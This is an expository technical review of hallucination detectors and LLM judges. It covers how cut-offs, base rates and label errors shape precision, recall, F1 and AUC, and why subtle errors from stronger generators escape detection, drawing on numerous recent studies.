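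The right cut-off for filtering single answers also depends on the true hallucination rate. Suppose half of the first generator's answers that score 0.5 are hallucinated. The odds of hallucination were 1 to 9 before the check and are even after it, so a score of 0.5 multiplies the odds by nine. For the better generator, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same score raises them only to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. A developer who wants to block answers that are more likely hallucinated than not would need a much stricter cut-off for the better generator, even if the detector responded to both generators in the same way.

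*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested one detector on six generators whose true rates ran from 9.3% to 55.8%. The detector classifies the activations of a second model, and its cut-off was kept at 0.5 throughout. Its F1 was 0.76 on all the answers together but about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, whose true rates were near 10%. The lower rates probably explain much, but not all, of the drop in F1. If precision and recall had both been 76% on the combined answers, the same recall and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.52 at a true rate of 10%. The detector was also somewhat worse at ranking these two generators' answers. Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new cut-off when the true rate differs from that of the test data.

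A detector's recall and specificity can change a lot from one generator to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus one, where zero is no better than chance) was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. No single cut-off or accuracy figure could describe the judge for both generators.

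A stricter cut-off improves precision only if wrong flags score lower than right ones. Chegini and colleagues found that when a detector wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its confidence in wrong flags tended to rise as the reasoning went on, sometimes to near certainty. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but the detector caught fewer hallucinations at the strictest cut-offs because it was as confident in its wrong flags as in its right ones.

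Another possible cut-off is the number of times a claim must fail when the check is repeated. Masimov and colleagues ran their detector with four different ways of retrieving passages from the guidelines. Of the distinct claims flagged at least once, 37% were truly hallucinated. Requiring at least three flags raised precision to 51% but kept only 64% of the confirmed errors. Requiring all four raised precision to just 56%, presumably because the same model did every check and often repeated its mistakes.

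### How false alarms add up over claims

Suppose a detector flags an answer if it flags any of the answer's claims. If it flags each sound claim with probability a and its mistakes are independent, it passes all n claims of a sound answer with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so it flags the answer with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If the detector wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, it flags 10% of sound answers with five claims, 33% of those with twenty and 64% of those with fifty. To keep false alarms on twenty-claim answers down to 5%, it can flag no more than about one sound claim in 390.

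The extra flags can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose an answer has twenty claims, one of them hallucinated, and the detector has a 30% chance of catching that one. It will flag the answer 52% of the time, because in another 22% of cases it misses the hallucinated claim but flags a sound one. Both outcomes count as catches when recall is measured by answer, although in the second the flag points a reviewer to the wrong claim.

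In practice the detector's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all the claims in an answer share a source, and a confusing or badly retrieved source can cause several mistakes in the same answer. Suppose one answer in ten has such a source, and the detector flags 20% of the sound claims in those answers and none elsewhere. The average is still 2% per claim, but the detector flags only about 10% of sound twenty-claim answers, instead of the 33% expected if its mistakes were independent. If it flagged either every claim in a sound answer or none, the figure would be 2%. All three cases average 0.4 false flags per answer, but clustering concentrates them in fewer answers. Clustering can also lower recall when an answer contains several bad claims, because a detector that misses one is then more likely to miss the others.

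A developer can measure how much errors cluster by using human labels for individual claims. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of programs that mark mathematics answers, uses the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation in errors between groups with the variation within them. It is near zero when errors are independent and one when the judgments in each group are either all right or all wrong. It would be about 0.18 in the example with one confusing source in ten.

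A false alarm rate of 2% per claim may be optimistic for small LLM judges. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five open models' sentence-level judgments with a human annotator's on four collections of summaries. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. These figures include both misses and false alarms.

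However, some apparent false alarms are correct. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful as a whole but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences against their sources and found that 61 were unfaithful. People seem to accept a summary that is mostly right, so their labels can understate the precision of a detector that applies the strict rule.

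### What accuracy, F1 and AUC hide

A single summary figure can move in the opposite direction from precision. In the three invented cases, precision falls from A to B and again from B to C, but accuracy is higher in both B and C than in A.

| Case | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 91.5% | 0.59 | 77.5% |
| B | 20% | 94.3% | 0.30 | 77.5% |
| C | 11% | 93.7% | 0.16 | 62.5% |

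Accuracy mostly reflects the many sound answers that the detector passes. Agreement between detectors can mislead for the same reason. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three checkers on 300 citations, most of them sound. Any two checkers agreed on 83% to 92% of the citations, but when one flagged a citation, the other also flagged it only about 27% to 30% of the time.

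F1 doesn't count correct answers that the detector passes, and it depends heavily on the share of answers that are hallucinated. If that share is t, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2t / (1 + t). In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions and 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. *HalluScan* chose cut-offs to maximise F1 in one subject and applied them in another. Cut-offs from the subjects with high hallucination rates gave an F1 of 0.06 on commonsense questions, little better than flagging everything.

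F1 can also rank detectors in the wrong order for a particular use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot fabricated or inaccurate references, using a sample in which 54% were bad. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references but flagged 70% of the valid ones, for an F1 of 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad references and flagged 5% of the valid ones, for an F1 of 0.63. If only 2% of references were bad, the same rates would give DeepSeek an F1 of about 0.05 and Gemini about 0.24, reversing their order.

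Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the true hallucination rate, and Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge to compare models because it rises and falls with Youden's J. But it doesn't show which kind of error dominates. A detector with 60% recall and 95% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with 95% recall and 60% specificity. At a true rate of 2%, the first would report a rate of 6% and the second 41%.

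In one example, Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A has 76% recall and 85% specificity, and Judge B has 57% recall and 92% specificity. Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but they prefer Judge A because its balanced accuracy is 81%, compared with 75% for Judge B. That is reasonable for comparing models, since Judge A preserves more of the difference between their violation rates. But Judge B would be better for someone who planned to publish the raw rate, since it flags 11.6% of the responses and Judge A flags 19.6%, while the true rate is 8.3%.

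AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including those that no developer would use. It is also unaffected by the true rate, so it would be identical in cases A and B. On the two generators where Rathmayr and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.40, its AUC was still above 0.81. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors trained on one model's text usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of their original performance when tested on another's. However, a detector can rank two generators' answers equally well and still need a different cut-off for each.

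Combining generators can also inflate AUC. Rathmayr and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.894 on all six generators together, but its AUCs on the individual generators averaged 0.857. In the combined test, a detector raises its AUC by scoring answers from an error-prone generator higher than answers from a reliable one, even if the detector can't separate good answers from bad ones within either generator.

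A useful report gives recall and specificity separately, at the cut-off used, along with the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Collot and colleagues advise looking at all four counts, and Fiedler asks for confidence intervals and separate figures for each generator. The intervals matter because hallucinated answers are often scarce. If a detector catches 12 of 20, its true recall could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, and even Lin and colleagues' 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall of around 83%. The report should also state the share of hallucinated answers in the test sample and whether the figures count claims or whole answers. Readers can then use the formula to estimate precision at a different hallucination rate, provided that recall and specificity stay the same.

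## Do detectors mostly miss errors or mostly raise false alarms?

Some detectors miss most errors, and others flag most error-free answers. Whether a detector mostly misses errors or mostly raises false alarms can also change when a developer rewrites its prompt or when researchers correct the labels they test it against.

If a detector's recall is higher than its precision, its false alarms outnumber its misses, and if its precision is higher, its misses outnumber its false alarms. This is because recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged answers divided by the number of hallucinated ones. For example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a precision of 40% flags twice as many answers as are hallucinated, while one with the figures reversed flags half as many.

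### Lenient judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 LLM judges on feedback that language models had written for students, explaining the mistakes in 366 Python programs from high-school assignments. Human experts marked nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of those models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (specificity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (recall).

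This differed from a usual hallucination test because only about a fifth of the invalid feedback referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. The rest made wrong suggestions, and to spot those, a judge had to work out what the program did, which is harder than comparing an answer with a source. The judges included GPT-4o mini, but also GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were newer and generally more capable than the six models whose feedback the experts had marked.

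In 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge exactly at those two limits would miss 56 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly flag 37 valid ones, so the measured rate would be 5.6%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the best recall of any judge (53.5%) and a specificity of 83.8%. It still missed nearly half of the invalid feedback, but valid feedback is so much more common that these rates would produce about 150 false alarms and only 35 misses per 1,000 pieces of feedback. It would therefore flag 19% of the feedback as invalid, two and a half times the true rate. For one generator, Qwen Coder Plus, the 14 judges' estimates of the invalid share ranged from 2.4% to 24.8%, while the experts' figure was 7.2%.

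Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote had a recall of 19%. Flagging any feedback that at least four judges rejected raised recall to 31%, with a specificity of 95.5%. Requiring fewer rejections could have raised recall to 74% at most, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

Judges can be even more lenient in a specialised field. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, a 2026 study of mental-health chatbots, GPT judges caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations in one collection of replies and 1.6% in another. But when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 looked for omissions (important points missing from a reply), it caught all of them, and more than four in five of its flags were false alarms. These results involved different models and different types of error, so either could explain the difference.

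### Detectors that flag too much

Osiris, the detector that Shan and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models, errs mostly by raising false alarms. The table compares its results on RAGTruth, the collection of human-labelled answers, with those of GPT-4o and the Qwen models before fine-tuning.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged per hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris 7B | 36.6% | 93.8% | 2.6 |
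| GPT-4o | 44.6% | 71.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 40.2% | 66.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after fine-tuning | 35.3% | 85.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before fine-tuning | 23.8% | 5.8% | 0.2 |

Osiris 7B caught far more hallucinations than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, but nearly two in three of its flags were wrong. Its high recall is less impressive because it flags so many answers. If a third of the answers were hallucinated, for example, Osiris would have flagged 85% of all answers, including about 80% of the sound ones, compared with about 44% of the sound ones for GPT-4o.

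Shan and colleagues chose recall over precision so that human reviewers could concentrate on flagged answers instead of reading everything. But if the detector flags 85% of the answers, the reviewers save little work.

The 3-billion-parameter model missed almost every hallucination before fine-tuning, but afterwards it caught most of them and its errors were mostly false alarms instead. Some of the original misses may have occurred because the small models had trouble with the required output format.

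Larger judges can also raise too many false alarms. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B followed RAGTruth's instructions to mark hallucinated passages in answers from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In a checked sample, most of its errors were false alarms, particularly in list-like answers, and clear misses were rare.

### Small and large judges on real conversations

Many tests use hallucinations that researchers deliberately produced. AuthenHallu, the test from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), instead uses 400 conversations that people had with language models in 2023. Human annotators labelled 251 of its 800 answers (31.4%) as hallucinated. Of these, 157 conflicted with known facts and 85 with the user's request, for example by answering a different question. The other nine contradicted themselves or the conversation.

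Six open models then judged each answer without a source to check it against. The table adds each model's number of missed errors and false alarms, calculated from its precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Misses | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 181 | 43 | 14.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 126 | 107 | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 128 | 103 | 28.3% |
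| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 70 | 155 | 42.0% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 89 | 94 | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 136 | 87 | 25.3% |

All three small judges had more misses than false alarms. The larger judges erred in different directions. Gemma-3-27B had more than twice as many false alarms as misses, while Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, missed more hallucinations than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen-3-32B's estimate was within a percentage point of the true hallucination rate because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but it missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and more than a third of its flags were wrong.

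Small judges do not always lean towards misses. *Delulu* (2026) tested eight judges on equal numbers of correct and hallucinated code completions. Precision was 93% to 99% for the top six judges and 77% to 86% for the two smallest, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Recall ranged from 72% to 94% across all eight, and the study identifies missed hallucinations as the main weakness of every judge.

Judging AuthenHallu may also be easier than judging a current production model. One older model, Vicuna-13B, wrote the answers in nearly half of the conversations, and most of the judges are newer than the models they judged. The labels are uncertain too, because the three annotators agreed only moderately on whether an answer was hallucinated. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

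### Defects that never reached the verdict

A system can miss an error even after its judge has described it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders by chat for brands in South-East Asia. They ran simulated conversations, each with five to nine customer messages, and compared the system's automatic checks with a human review of the full transcripts. The problems included hallucinations, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, and other failures, such as not placing an order after the customer had confirmed it.

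In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring patterns of problems, and the judge's pipeline had captured two (22%). With so few patterns, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the system's gate, which gives the final pass or fail, caught none. One batch appears to be part of the other, so the two captured patterns presumably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

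The judge gives each conversation three scores, for personalisation, brand voice and understanding the customer's intent, and can add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote 125 such notes in 220 conversations, and 114 of them described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The rubric has no category for either, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The judge put this under brand voice too, although it should have raised a safety question.

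Even a suitable category would not have been enough, because the gate does not read the judge's scores or notes. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

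The study names neither the judge's model nor the agent's, so the judge may or may not have been weaker than the agent. A stronger judge would probably have made little difference as long as the gate ignored its output.

The judge's notes may also have included many false alarms, even though the gate misses nearly everything. The judge wrote a note for 57% of the 220 conversations. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). The sample may not match the 220 conversations, and each reader probably missed some defects, but the difference is large. Zhang, Wang and Lei did not measure specificity, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

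### Are the false alarms really false?

Some apparent false alarms are correct flags on mislabelled answers, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou found with summaries. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) investigated this using two collections of human-labelled news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every summary. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

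When at least one model had flagged a summary that was labelled sound, the reviewers usually agreed that it was hallucinated. They did so for 16 of the 17 such summaries in QAGS-C and 56 of the 61 in SummEval. They changed labels from hallucinated to sound less often. Across both collections, at least one model had passed 63 summaries labelled hallucinated, and the reviewers decided that 28 of these were sound.

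The published percentages imply the following errors on the 235 QAGS-C summaries, before and after the review.

| Judge | False alarms, original labels | Misses, original labels | False alarms, revised labels | Misses, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11 | 22 | 1 | 22 |

Gemini raised slightly more false alarms than it missed errors under the original labels, but nearly all its remaining errors under the revised labels are misses. With the revised labels, its accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, at 3.8 and 2.3 percentage points, and the researchers estimated them by assuming that the 142 unreviewed cases would follow the same pattern as the reviewed ones.

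The corrected labels also raised the true hallucination rate, from 51.9% to 56.2% of summaries in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The SummEval increase appears to include corrections from only the 100 reviewed cases. If the other 142 cases had produced corrections at the same rate, the SummEval figure would be about 23.5%.

These results probably favour the models somewhat. The reviewers saw each model's explanation and the words it had flagged, which may have persuaded them to agree with it. They also reviewed only disagreements, so any mistake the original annotators shared with both models stayed in the data.

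RAGTruth has a similar problem on a larger scale. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators re-examined 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of passages marked as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the wider test set. Two of them reviewed each of the 1,546 answers where a language model's label differed from the original. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original ones.

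Under the new labels, some detectors appear to miss many more hallucinations and raise fewer false alarms. LettuceDetect's precision and recall for whole answers were both near 80% on the original labels, but 91% and 55% in Yu and colleagues' test with the wider set of new labels. Vectara's HHEM had similar figures, 89% and 61%. On the 408 re-examined answers, HHEM raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinations. Evidently, many flags that would have counted as false alarms under the original labels were correct. But the wider relabelling began with a language model's objections, so it may favour detectors that work in a similar way, including the researchers' own.

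Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 collections and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. People had marked most of the mislabelled claims as unsupported when the document did support them, so a detector that correctly passed them would have been counted as missing errors. One ambiguous claim was about the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, but the article only called the team "United". Whether the article supports the claim depends on whether the reader may use outside knowledge.

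When Seo and colleagues corrected these labels and removed the ambiguous claims, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the detectors, and OpenAI's larger reasoning model o1 overtook it. The small detector's apparent advantage over stronger models had come partly from faulty test data.

Trained annotators still make errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators who had completed two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Error rates this high can easily exceed the false-alarm rate being measured, especially for a detector with high specificity.

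### What makes a detector lean one way

Training data is one influence on whether a detector misses errors or raises false alarms. About half of the examples used to train Osiris were hallucinated, which may have led it to flag too much on a test set where hallucinations were less common. Fine-tuning raised recall at all four model sizes, while precision rose at three and fell at the largest. LettuceDetect may instead miss too much because it was trained on RAGTruth's original labels. If annotators overlooked certain kinds of hallucination, the detector would have learned to accept them. This would help explain its low recall on the corrected labels, though nobody has tested it by training the same detector on both the original and corrected labels.

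An LLM judge's balance of misses and false alarms depends partly on how its prompt defines an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for factual correctness. When the prompt asked about faithfulness, most of the judges' errors were false alarms, as one would expect if they were flagging true statements that lacked support. Asking about factual correctness instead reduced the imbalance for nearly all the judges. Giving the faithfulness prompt the same structure as the correctness prompt made no detectable difference, so the change in criterion seems to have caused the reduction.

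Telling a judge to focus on one kind of error can also make it raise more false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written reasoning and tested three prompts. The judge caught 31% of omitted steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that defined each type of error, with no extra false alarms. A prompt that focused on omissions raised this to 90%, but the share of sound reasoning that the judge flagged rose from 20% to 50%, and it became worse at finding other errors. Tuning a prompt to catch one known type of error may therefore increase false alarms and still miss unanticipated ones.

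Extra context can have a similar effect. When Ren and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the first exchange of a conversation before it judged the second answer, it flagged 390 answers, up from 226. Its recall increased to 61%, but its precision fell to 39%. With the same context, Llama-3.3-70B flagged slightly fewer answers.

The cut-off and the rule for combining claims set the balance between misses and false alarms more directly. HHEM raised no false alarms on the 408 re-examined answers at its usual cut-off of 0.5, so a developer could probably have caught more hallucinations by requiring a higher support score. HallDetect is more prone to false alarms because it flags a whole answer if even one claim is contradicted. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice for audits, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

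The choice of model can shift the balance even when the rule stays the same. Yu and colleagues' detector also flags an answer if any claim fails. When GPT-4o mini split and judged the claims, the detector had 78% precision and 92% recall on the wider set of new labels. With GLM-4.7, which the researchers describe as a stronger model, it missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, with recall rising to 99% and precision falling to 66%.

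A rubric can cause misses if it has no category for an error, as the ordering agent shows, and false alarms if it puts different faults in the same category. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers checked its answers with Lynx-70B, a specialised hallucination detector. Lynx caught almost all the hallucinations, but its precision was only 36% to 57% because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. The developers then had GPT-5 sort the flagged answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases, and counted only the first two as hallucinations. Like HaluGate's second step, this can remove false alarms but cannot recover misses.

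## Why do fluent but subtly wrong responses escape detection?

Subtle errors lack the visible signs of trouble that some wrong answers contain, such as a contradiction or a figure that appears nowhere in the source. To catch a subtle error, a detector has to work out exactly what the answer claims and what the source supports.

Suppose the source is this: "In a trial at three hospitals, the drug shortened recovery by two days in patients over 65. Younger patients did not benefit. The drug may also reduce the risk of infection." The four summaries below are all wrong.

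| Summary | Fault | What a detector has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The drug shortened recovery in patients over 65, but no patients recovered faster. | It contradicts itself | Compare the two halves of the summary, even without the source |
| The drug shortened recovery by five days in patients over 65. | One number is wrong | Find the matching sentence and compare the numbers |
| The drug also reduces the risk of infection. | It drops the qualifier "may" | Treat a possibility and a fact as different claims |
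| The drug shortened patients' recovery by two days. | It widens the scope from older patients to all patients | Work out that "patients" now includes younger ones, who did not benefit |

The last two summaries consist almost entirely of words from the source, so a detector that relies even partly on similar wording will tend to rate them well-supported. The fourth is the hardest to detect, because the first sentence of the source seems to support it and the evidence against it is in the second sentence.

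### Better generators make fewer obvious errors

*Variation in Verification* provides the clearest evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. The study used 15 general language models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters), each as both a generator and a detector. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, then judged a sample of all the models' responses without seeing the correct answers. It wrote out its reasoning before giving each verdict.

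A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, which could make its errors look harder to detect than they are. The researchers therefore calculated recall only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each generator per problem.

Recall fell sharply as the generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the detectors showed this general pattern in all three subjects. Specificity was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators, so the better the generator, the closer the detectors came to accepting every answer. Although Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, it was the less capable model, solving about 40% of one group of hard mathematics problems while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%.

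The researchers argue that strong models' wrong answers escape detection because they contain fewer surface errors. They had GPT-4.1 mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The share of wrong answers with these faults fell as the generators became more capable. In the cases the researchers read closely, a strong model typically overlooked a possibility early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, while a weak model contradicted itself.

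This explanation is plausible, but GPT-4.1 mini, which counted the surface errors, is itself a small LLM judge. It may have missed more of them in the strong models' answers, which would exaggerate the trend. The researchers also did not test whether recall would fall if the surface errors were removed from weak models' answers.

Using a better detector helped less as the generators improved. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a detector shrank because both missed more errors. Filtering a strong generator's mathematics answers with either detector raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. Two detectors that reason at length before answering also caught fewer errors from stronger generators. Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that a model would recognise a wrong solution to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics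 problems, yet their balanced accuracies as detectors on those problems differed by about 10 points.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of their time. The problems came from recent mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong. The table shows how well some of the general models judged the same steps. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

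| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Share of steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.2% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.3% | 93.1% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.3% | 96.8% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 98.4% | 5% |

The weak detectors accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B marked only 5% of steps as wrong, about an eighth of the true share. Parameter count was again a poor guide to performance, since gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did far better than two models more than three times its size. Part of its advantage came from long reasoning. When Pandit and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort from high to low, the harmonic mean of its recall and specificity fell from 71% to 60%.

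Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, and it did poorly at detecting errors from the other two. But stronger generators did not always make errors that were harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even for Gemini.

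The grading rule may make recall look somewhat worse. The experts marked every step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a detector that overlooked one mistake could be counted as missing several. Scoring whole solutions instead of steps avoids this, but the weak detectors still did badly. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged at least one step in 59% of the flawed solutions, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 16%.

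One of the missed errors resembles the fourth drug summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human graders noticed the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning it.

These results apply only partly to summaries and other free text. Most of the *Hard2Verify* problems ask for a proof instead of a single final answer, but each step is still either right or wrong, and the detector has to work out which without a source. A detector that checks a summary can compare it with the source, so its recall may fall less as generators improve. Some of the reasoning problems in *Variation in Verification* are closer to checking a summary, since they ask whether a conclusion follows from a few given statements, and recall on the reasoning problems fell too. The likely mechanism also seems general, because a model that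 stops contradicting itself in mathematics has probably stopped doing so in prose. But that is no reason to expect a drop as steep as the one from 68% to 17%.

### Summaries on which detectors disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects subtle errors in summaries. The researchers, many of whom worked at Vectara, started with summaries from the company's leaderboard, written by ten models from eight families. They ran five detectors: HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, the entailment model True-NLI, and LLM judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They considered a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten, so that people wouldn't spend time labelling errors that software already catches. After removing garbled passages and ones that required specialist sports knowledge, they had 66 passages and 660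 summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect phrases and gave each one of three labels.

- **Unwanted:** The phrase contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither supported nor true. One example turns "The Earth was believed flat" into "The Earth was flat", and another turns "Penguins cannot fly" into "No birds can fly".
- **Benign:** The source does not support the phrase, but common knowledge or simple reasoning does. One summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although the source only named its directors and writers.
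- **Questionable:** Reasonable people could disagree. A train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late in the source might be "almost 3 hours" late in the summary.

The boundaries between labels are not always convincing. One source gave the number of confirmed cases in China and elsewhere on 22 February 2020, and the summary called them cases of "the disease". The annotators labelled this unwanted because the source never mentioned a disease. Many readers would call it benign, but a detector that passes the summary is counted as having missed a hallucination. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion it reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted cases. How the other two labels are treated affects both the detectors' scores and the ranking of the generators.

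Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and tested twelve detectors. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, close to chance. GPT-4-Turbo did best but was only about six points ahead of the far smaller HHEM-2.1-Open.

Tamber and colleagues later compared detectors on FaithBench and three other collections, leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. The summaries in AggreFact came from models that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by newer models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but their creators did not use detector disagreement to select them. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o received the same prompt.

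| Detector | Helped select FaithBench? | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | No | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

HHEM-2.1-Open did 24 points worse on FaithBench than on the older models' summaries. Bao and colleagues chose FaithBench's articles for disagreement among a set of detectors that included HHEM-2.1-Open. When detectors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so selecting for disagreement also selects for their mistakes. The lower score is therefore not enough to show that modern models' errors are too subtle for HHEM-2.1-Open.

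By a rough calculation, selecting summaries on which the detectors disagree could by itself explain about 8 points of HHEM's 24-point drop. Suppose the five detectors are each right on 76.6% of summaries and their mistakes are independent. They would all be right on 26% of the summaries and almost never all be wrong. On the rest, where they disagree, each would be right only 68% of the time. If the other four detectors were more accurate than HHEM, HHEM would more often be the one that disagreed with the others, and selection would explain more of the drop.

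The use of detectors to choose FaithBench's articles can't fully explain detectors' lower scores there, because MiniCheck and Qwen2.5-72B weren't used to choose the articles and also did 20 to 24 points worse. Newer generators don't seem to explain the drop either. On RAGTruth and TofuEval, MiniCheck did about as well as on the older summaries, and the two general models did slightly better. Only HHEM was clearly worse, even though its training data included part of RAGTruth. Most likely, passages that confuse some detectors tend to confuse others too. FaithBench measures how detectors do on hard cases, and its scores are a poor guide to how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

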